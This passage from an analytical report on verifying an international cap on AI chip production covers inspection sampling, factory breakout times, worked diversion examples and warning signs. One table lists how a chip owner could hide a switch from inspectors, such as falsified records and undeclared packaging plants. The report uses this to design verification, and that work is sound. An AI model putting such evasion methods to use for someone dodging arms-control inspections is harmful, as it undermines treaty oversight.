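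The masks do not show which fuses the maker will burn or what memory a packager will add, and BIS found that a foundry may not be free to study the customer's design file. Inspectors would therefore need access to the testing and packaging plants as well as the foundry.

Such access would expose more than a uranium measurement does. A gamma reading gives the product's enrichment without revealing how the centrifuges work, but slices through a chip reveal a good deal about how the factory made it. Ahmad and Wagner used the spacing of the fins to reconstruct SMIC's probable sequence of patterning steps. American and Chinese inspectors could learn similar things about each other's factories.

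Companies lose little more when inspectors examine chips already on sale, because competitors can buy the same chips and TechInsights sells its analyses. They have more to lose from inspections of unreleased chips, masks, design files and yield records. Few proposals have dealt with this risk. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only three included inspections of chip factories. The two proposals that would cap chip production would also track it, but neither included factory inspections.

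Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge plants agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, under restrictions that protected the designs. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a weapon component but display only a pass or fail result. A comparable machine could image a die and report only whether its area and matrix units exceeded the limits. Nobody appears to have built one for chips, and both sides would have to trust the machine and its software. The IAEA's practice of relabelling samples and using at least two laboratories would be easier to copy.

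### How many chips to test

Suppose a factory sells capped chips under a permitted label, and they make up 1 percent of the chips with that label. The chance that one random chip is correctly labelled is 0.99, so the chance that all n chips in a sample are correctly labelled is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. For 95 percent confidence of finding at least one false label, that chance must be no more than 0.05:

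n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The inspectors therefore need 299 chips. For small shares, dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same answer. The number barely depends on the size of the batch, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample.

| Share mislabelled | Random samples needed | Mislabelled chips per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 10,000 |
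| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 100 |

A sample of 300 chips could easily miss a dangerous number of hidden ones. If a factory hid 1,000 H100s among a million permitted chips, inspectors would have only a 26 percent chance of finding any of them. Those 1,000 chips could reach the proposed training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month.

The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a mislabelled chip. If it does so only half the time, the inspectors need 598 samples. If the firmware hides the extra speed every time, benchmarks can't detect it, and the inspectors have to open some chips.

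Destroying 300 accelerators worth $25,000 each would cost $7.5 million before any laboratory work. It would be cheaper to X-ray and benchmark all 300, return most of them, open about 30, and examine a few from each set of masks under the microscope. Opening 30 is enough to find a difference that affects 10 percent of the chips, but not one that affects 1 percent. Fewer chips need to go under the microscope because dies made with the same masks share a layout.

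Inspectors can save more effort by sorting products before they sample. If 10,000 accelerators were hidden among a year's 250 million 3 nm phone processors, inspectors would need about 75,000 random samples to detect them. But an H100's package is far larger than a phone processor's, so a camera on the packaging line could pick it out. Inspectors should take their random samples mainly from products near the limit, such as gaming cards and small accelerators.

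Inspectors, not the maker, have to choose which chips to check. They should choose them after packaging and final testing, once the maker has burned the fuses and installed the firmware. A clean sample is evidence only about the batch it came from, so inspectors would also have to monitor the factory's output over time.

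## Estimating how fast a factory could switch to capped chips

Inspectors cannot determine what a factory will make next by sampling its finished chips, even if every chip in the sample is permitted. TSMC makes phone processors and AI accelerators on the same process nodes, so a plant limited to permitted chips already has most of the machines it needs to make capped ones. Breakout time for chips is the time between the decision to break the cap and the first large delivery of AI servers.

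### With and without a finished design

How long a factory would take to switch depends mainly on whether its owner already has a tested accelerator design and the masks for it. Under a cap, unlike a ban, some companies would still make accelerators legally, so tested designs and masks would exist. Companies rarely publish how long each step takes, and most of the durations below are rough estimates.

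| Step | Design and masks exist | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | none | 1 to 3 years |
| Mask making | none | 1 to 2 months |
| Prototypes and corrections | none | 6 to 12 months |
| Wafer processing | 3 to 4 months at 5 nm | the same |
| HBM production | about 5 months, alongside wafer processing | no extra time |
| Packaging | 1 to 2 months | the same |
| Chip testing | 2 to 4 weeks | the same |
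| Server assembly and testing | 1 to 2 months | the same |
| Total | 8 to 10 months, or 6 to 9 with HBM in stock | 2 to 5 years |

For a newcomer, design is the slowest step. Google's engineers needed only 15 months to design, build and install the first TPU, but that was a simple 28 nm chip without HBM. Designers of a current accelerator also spend months simulating it, because fixing an error after the masks are made means remaking some of them. The 5 nm process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. In 2024 Nvidia had to change a Blackwell mask because too few chips worked, which reportedly delayed volume production by about three months.

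Wafer processing takes so long because the factory repeats a similar series of steps for each mask. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per mask, which gives 81 to 122 days at 5 nm. SemiAnalysis put the actual time at about three months, and expected 3 nm wafers to take much longer. A 28 nm process has roughly half as many masks and takes about half as long. Factories can rush a small batch ahead of the others, but not their whole output.

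A new product usually also needs yield learning, when engineers find and remove the causes of defects. A plant that has made phone chips on a node for two years has already done most of this work for accelerators on the same node. If it has cut defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre, the share of defect-free dies rises from 20 to 45 percent for an accelerator die of eight square centimetres.

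If the design already exists, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes the longest to make. Memory makers need roughly five months from starting a wafer to shipping a finished stack, so the processor dies would be ready first. An owner with a hidden stock of HBM could save a month or two.

Nvidia's H20 provides a rough check on these totals. When the United States reversed its halt on H20 exports in July 2025, The Information reported that TSMC had already given the H20's production capacity to other customers. Jensen Huang said that making new chips from scratch could take nine months, even though Nvidia already had the design and had sold the chip for more than a year.

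### How TSMC has moved capacity

Switching products within one node requires no new machines, only different masks and adjusted settings. A mask set works on only one process, so a 3 nm line could not use the H100's masks, but it could use those for Nvidia's Rubin or AMD's MI350. In July 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that server processors, GPUs and other accelerators all use the same leading-edge technologies, and that the company works with customers to divide the wafers among them. TSMC rates its largest plants, which process more than 100,000 wafers a month, as its most flexible and its fastest at processing wafers and raising output. These plants, which supply most of the world's phone processors, would also be the quickest to switch.

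AI chips have taken a growing share of this capacity, though there is less evidence that they have pushed phone chips out. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), phones brought in 26 percent of revenue in the first quarter, and their share fell to 21 percent by the third. But Market Business News reports that phone revenue fell by only 11 percent in the first quarter and 4 percent in the second, then rose by 10 percent in the third. Wei blamed expensive memory for weak sales of cheaper phones and PCs, and said TSMC did not favour some customers over others.

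Chiam and colleagues forecast a larger shift for 2027. With total 3 nm output at about 170,000 wafers a month, the rise they predict in AI's share would move more than 500,000 wafers a year to AI. This shift is planned, because many phone processors are moving to 2 nm anyway, and a government could force a faster one.

Moving a plant to a different node takes longer. TSMC has been converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm production since 2024. In Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Wei says this is relatively easy because the 5 nm and 3 nm plants are adjacent and connected, and that this isn't possible at every node. TSMC expected the conversion to reduce its gross margin by one to two percentage points in the second half of 2024. Global Semi Research describes a similar project at Fab 15B, a 7 nm-class plant, which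 aims to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year by reusing the existing staff and cleanroom.

New plants take much longer. Wei says they take two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its main 5 nm site, in January 2018 and began mass production in the second quarter of 2020, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm plant in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. Once a plant and its process are ready, output can rise quickly. Cadence describes an earlier case in which TSMC went from almost nothing to 50,000 wafers a month in three months.

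A country that already has a leading-edge phone chip plant could therefore break out in less than a year, while one that had to build the plant would need three to five years. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret plants for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity, so the main danger is a known plant switching to capped chips.

### From ordinary memory to HBM

Memory makers have also shown how fast they can change products. HBM and ordinary DRAM start on similar wafers, but HBM dies also need through-silicon vias, vertical channels that connect the layers of a stack. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies the tools for making these channels as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. The factory must then stack 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die.

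The Korean companies expanded quickly once they had the tools. TrendForce put Samsung and SK Hynix at about 45,000 HBM wafers a month each at the end of 2023. For 2024 it forecast 130,000 for Samsung and 120,000 to 125,000 for SK Hynix, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. Experience seems to matter as much as equipment. Micron had less experience with through-silicon vias, and TrendForce expected it to reach only 20,000 wafers a month, about half of what the industry had predicted.

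This shift contributed to the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Micron said that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, for the same capacity, and that HBM4 would not improve the ratio (*Micron Reveals HBM Requires Three Times More Wafer Area Than DDR5*, 2026). Each gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces about three gigabytes of DDR5. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory business, to supply larger customers.

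### Diverting 10,000 wafers

A worked example shows how much AI hardware a small diversion could produce. The number of complete dies on a 300 mm wafer is approximately

dies = π × 150<sup>2</sup> / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

where A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts incomplete dies at the edge. A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of an H100's (814 square millimetres) or about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. Suppose a plant diverts 10,000 wafers from phones to H100s, and 70 percent of the dies are good enough to sell, including those with some faulty blocks switched off:

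10,000 × 63 × 0.7 = 441,000 accelerators

441,000 × 80 GB ≈ 35 million GB of HBM

At 40 percent utilisation, these chips could match the training computation of Grok 4 in about 33 days. They would draw roughly 530 megawatts, so the owner would also need a site that can supply that much power.

The result depends on yield and on the product:

| Change to the example | Accelerators | HBM needed |
|---|---|---|
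| None | 441,000 | 35 million GB |
| Yield of 40 percent | 252,000 | 20 million GB |
| Yield of 90 percent | 567,000 | 45 million GB |
| H200s, with 141 GB each | 441,000 | 62 million GB |
| B200s, with two dies and 192 GB each | about 220,000 | 42 million GB |
| Only 1,000 wafers | 44,100 | 3.5 million GB |

The B200 row has half as many accelerators as the first row but slightly more total TPP. The diversion remains harmful under every change in yield or product.

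Phone makers would lose about 5 million processors, about 2 percent of the 250 million that their share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers can supply in 2026. Ten thousand wafers is about two days of TSMC's total 3 nm output, which also includes AI chips and other products.

The memory would not take long to make either. SemiAnalysis gives HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so 35 million GB would fill about 25,000 memory wafers if no area were wasted. If a third were wasted, it would take about 37,000 wafers, or four days of the capacity TrendForce forecast for 2024. At 29 packages per wafer, the accelerators would also need about 15,200 wafers of CoWoS packaging, or about four days of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026.

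So the existing industry could supply 441,000 accelerators from less than a week's output at each stage. Almost all of the breakout time would be spent waiting for wafers to pass through the process, so a larger diversion would take only slightly longer. But in 2026 the memory and packaging would have to come from other customers. Wei said in July that packaging was tight enough to limit customers' growth, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS was still strong in October.

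A much smaller diversion could break the strictest proposed training limit, 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Factories usually move wafers in boxes of 25. One box would yield about 1,100 H100s, which could reach that limit in less than four weeks. A third of a wafer would yield the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

### How enrichment plants compare

A stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent can cut an enrichment plant's breakout time from about twelve days to one, because most of the separative work is already done.

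A stock of finished phone processors gives a chip factory no such advantage, since nobody can turn them into accelerators. Even an unfinished phone wafer can't be used for accelerators once the factory has patterned its first layers. The factory has to start with blank wafers, so the switch takes months even for an experienced producer.

Unfinished accelerators are the closer equivalent of 20 percent uranium. An owner could store good, unpackaged H100 dies and HBM stacks. The remaining steps of packaging, testing and server assembly would take about 3 to 5 months. A cap that counted only finished accelerators would allow this stock to grow, so the parties would have to count dies and memory stacks as well.

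The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem. American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months, and negotiators wanted to extend this "breakout time" to at least a year. The agreement cut the number of installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and limited the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg at no more than 3.67 percent. Breakout time depends on both production capacity and existing stock, for chips as well as uranium.

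### Signs of a switch

Inspectors could notice a switch at several stages. The warning times below are based on the estimated durations and run from detection to the first delivery of servers.

| Sign | Warning time | How an owner could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Order for a new set of accelerator masks | 1 to 2 years | Use masks that already serve legal production |
| Unexplained HBM orders | 8 to 10 months | Build up a stock from legal purchases |
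| More wafer starts with accelerator masks | 6 to 9 months | Run small batches or falsify the records |
| Extra work at packaging plants | 3 to 5 months | Use an undeclared packaging plant |
| Orders for servers, power supplies and cooling | 1 to 2 months | Spread the orders among many buyers |

Mask orders give the longest warning, but only of new designs. If a company already makes accelerators within its quota, inspectors would have to check how many wafers it exposes with each mask set. Lithography machines record which mask they load, so inspectors could in principle compare these records with the quota. They would learn little from the total number of wafers, because phone and accelerator wafers on the same node take similar amounts of machine time.

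HBM orders are easier to interpret because phones and laptops do not use HBM. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by mkwsemiconductors, explains that the memory company or its contractor stacks, packages and tests each unit before sending it to the plant that joins it to a processor. Inspectors could count the stacks before they ship and again when they arrive. TSMC also lists HBM base dies among the products of its 3 nm node. Each stack needs one base die, so counting the dies would provide another count of the newest memory.

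Packaging gives less time to respond, but it is harder to explain away, because a large interposer holding several HBM stacks is clearly not part of a phone. If inspectors visit every month and see 15,000 extra wafers of such packages, they still have two to four months before the first servers arrive.

None of these totals would reveal a single box of 25 wafers. The chips from those wafers would need about 5,500 HBM stacks and 38 wafers of packaging, amounts small enough to pass for scrap or rounding errors. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking can work even with low limits on cluster size, because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. Their argument holds only if the records cover every accelerator wafer and every HBM stack, including rejected ones.

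### Capping memory or packaging instead

An agreement could lengthen breakout time by limiting the industry's capacity to make an essential component. Cutting logic wafer capacity would do this, but it would greatly harm phone and laptop buyers. HBM and the advanced packaging used for it are better candidates because few civil products need them.

If the parties allowed one million B200s a year and kept only enough capacity to produce them, the packaging plants could process about 5,200 wafers a month and the memory makers could produce about 16 million GB of HBM a month. Making the 441,000 H100s from the diverted wafers would use all the packaging capacity for almost three months and all the memory capacity for just over two. The first servers could still arrive on the original schedule, but the last would come later. Legal customers would also notice that their deliveries had stopped.

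A limit on HBM capacity would also benefit consumers. If memory makers used the wafers for DDR5 instead, each gigabyte of HBM they gave up could become about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. At that rate, the 35 million GB of HBM in the example would become more than 100 million GB, enough for almost nine million PCs with 12 GB each. Inspectors would also have few companies to visit. Mkwsemiconductors gives rough market shares of 55 percent for SK Hynix, 25 percent for Samsung and 20 percent for Micron.

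The memory limit would have to cover through-silicon via tools and stacking lines as well as current output, because ordinary DRAM wafers are plentiful. MTS's *HBM packaging is the bottleneck* claims that Micron and SK Hynix could double their DRAM wafer starts and still ship about as much HBM as before. This claim is probably too strong, since each additional stack also needs memory dies, but SemiAnalysis agrees that the tools are the main obstacle to conversion. If the agreement let companies keep idle tools, they could resume production quickly.

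Packaging capacity is harder to limit. Trade-press estimates suggest TSMC roughly tripled its CoWoS capacity between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. Customers are also considering a version of Intel's EMIB, and Wei welcomed the additional supply. A limit on CoWoS alone would shift orders to such alternatives, so an effective limit would need to cover any process that joins logic to HBM.

Neither limit would restrict accelerators without HBM, and many of those could still do pre-training. A factory could switch from phone processors to these accelerators without waiting for memory stacks, and their simpler packaging would also save time. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor logic wafers even under a strict cap on HBM.

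The notes from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest monitoring the production of HBM and logic dies, all later steps, and important inputs such as EUV machines. They also recommend stricter rules for selling chipmaking equipment than for selling chips, because a country could join the agreement, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. This fits the timing estimates, since a country that owns the plants, tools and masks can start producing more accelerators within a year of leaving. A country that had only bought accelerators would be left with a fixed number of aging chips.
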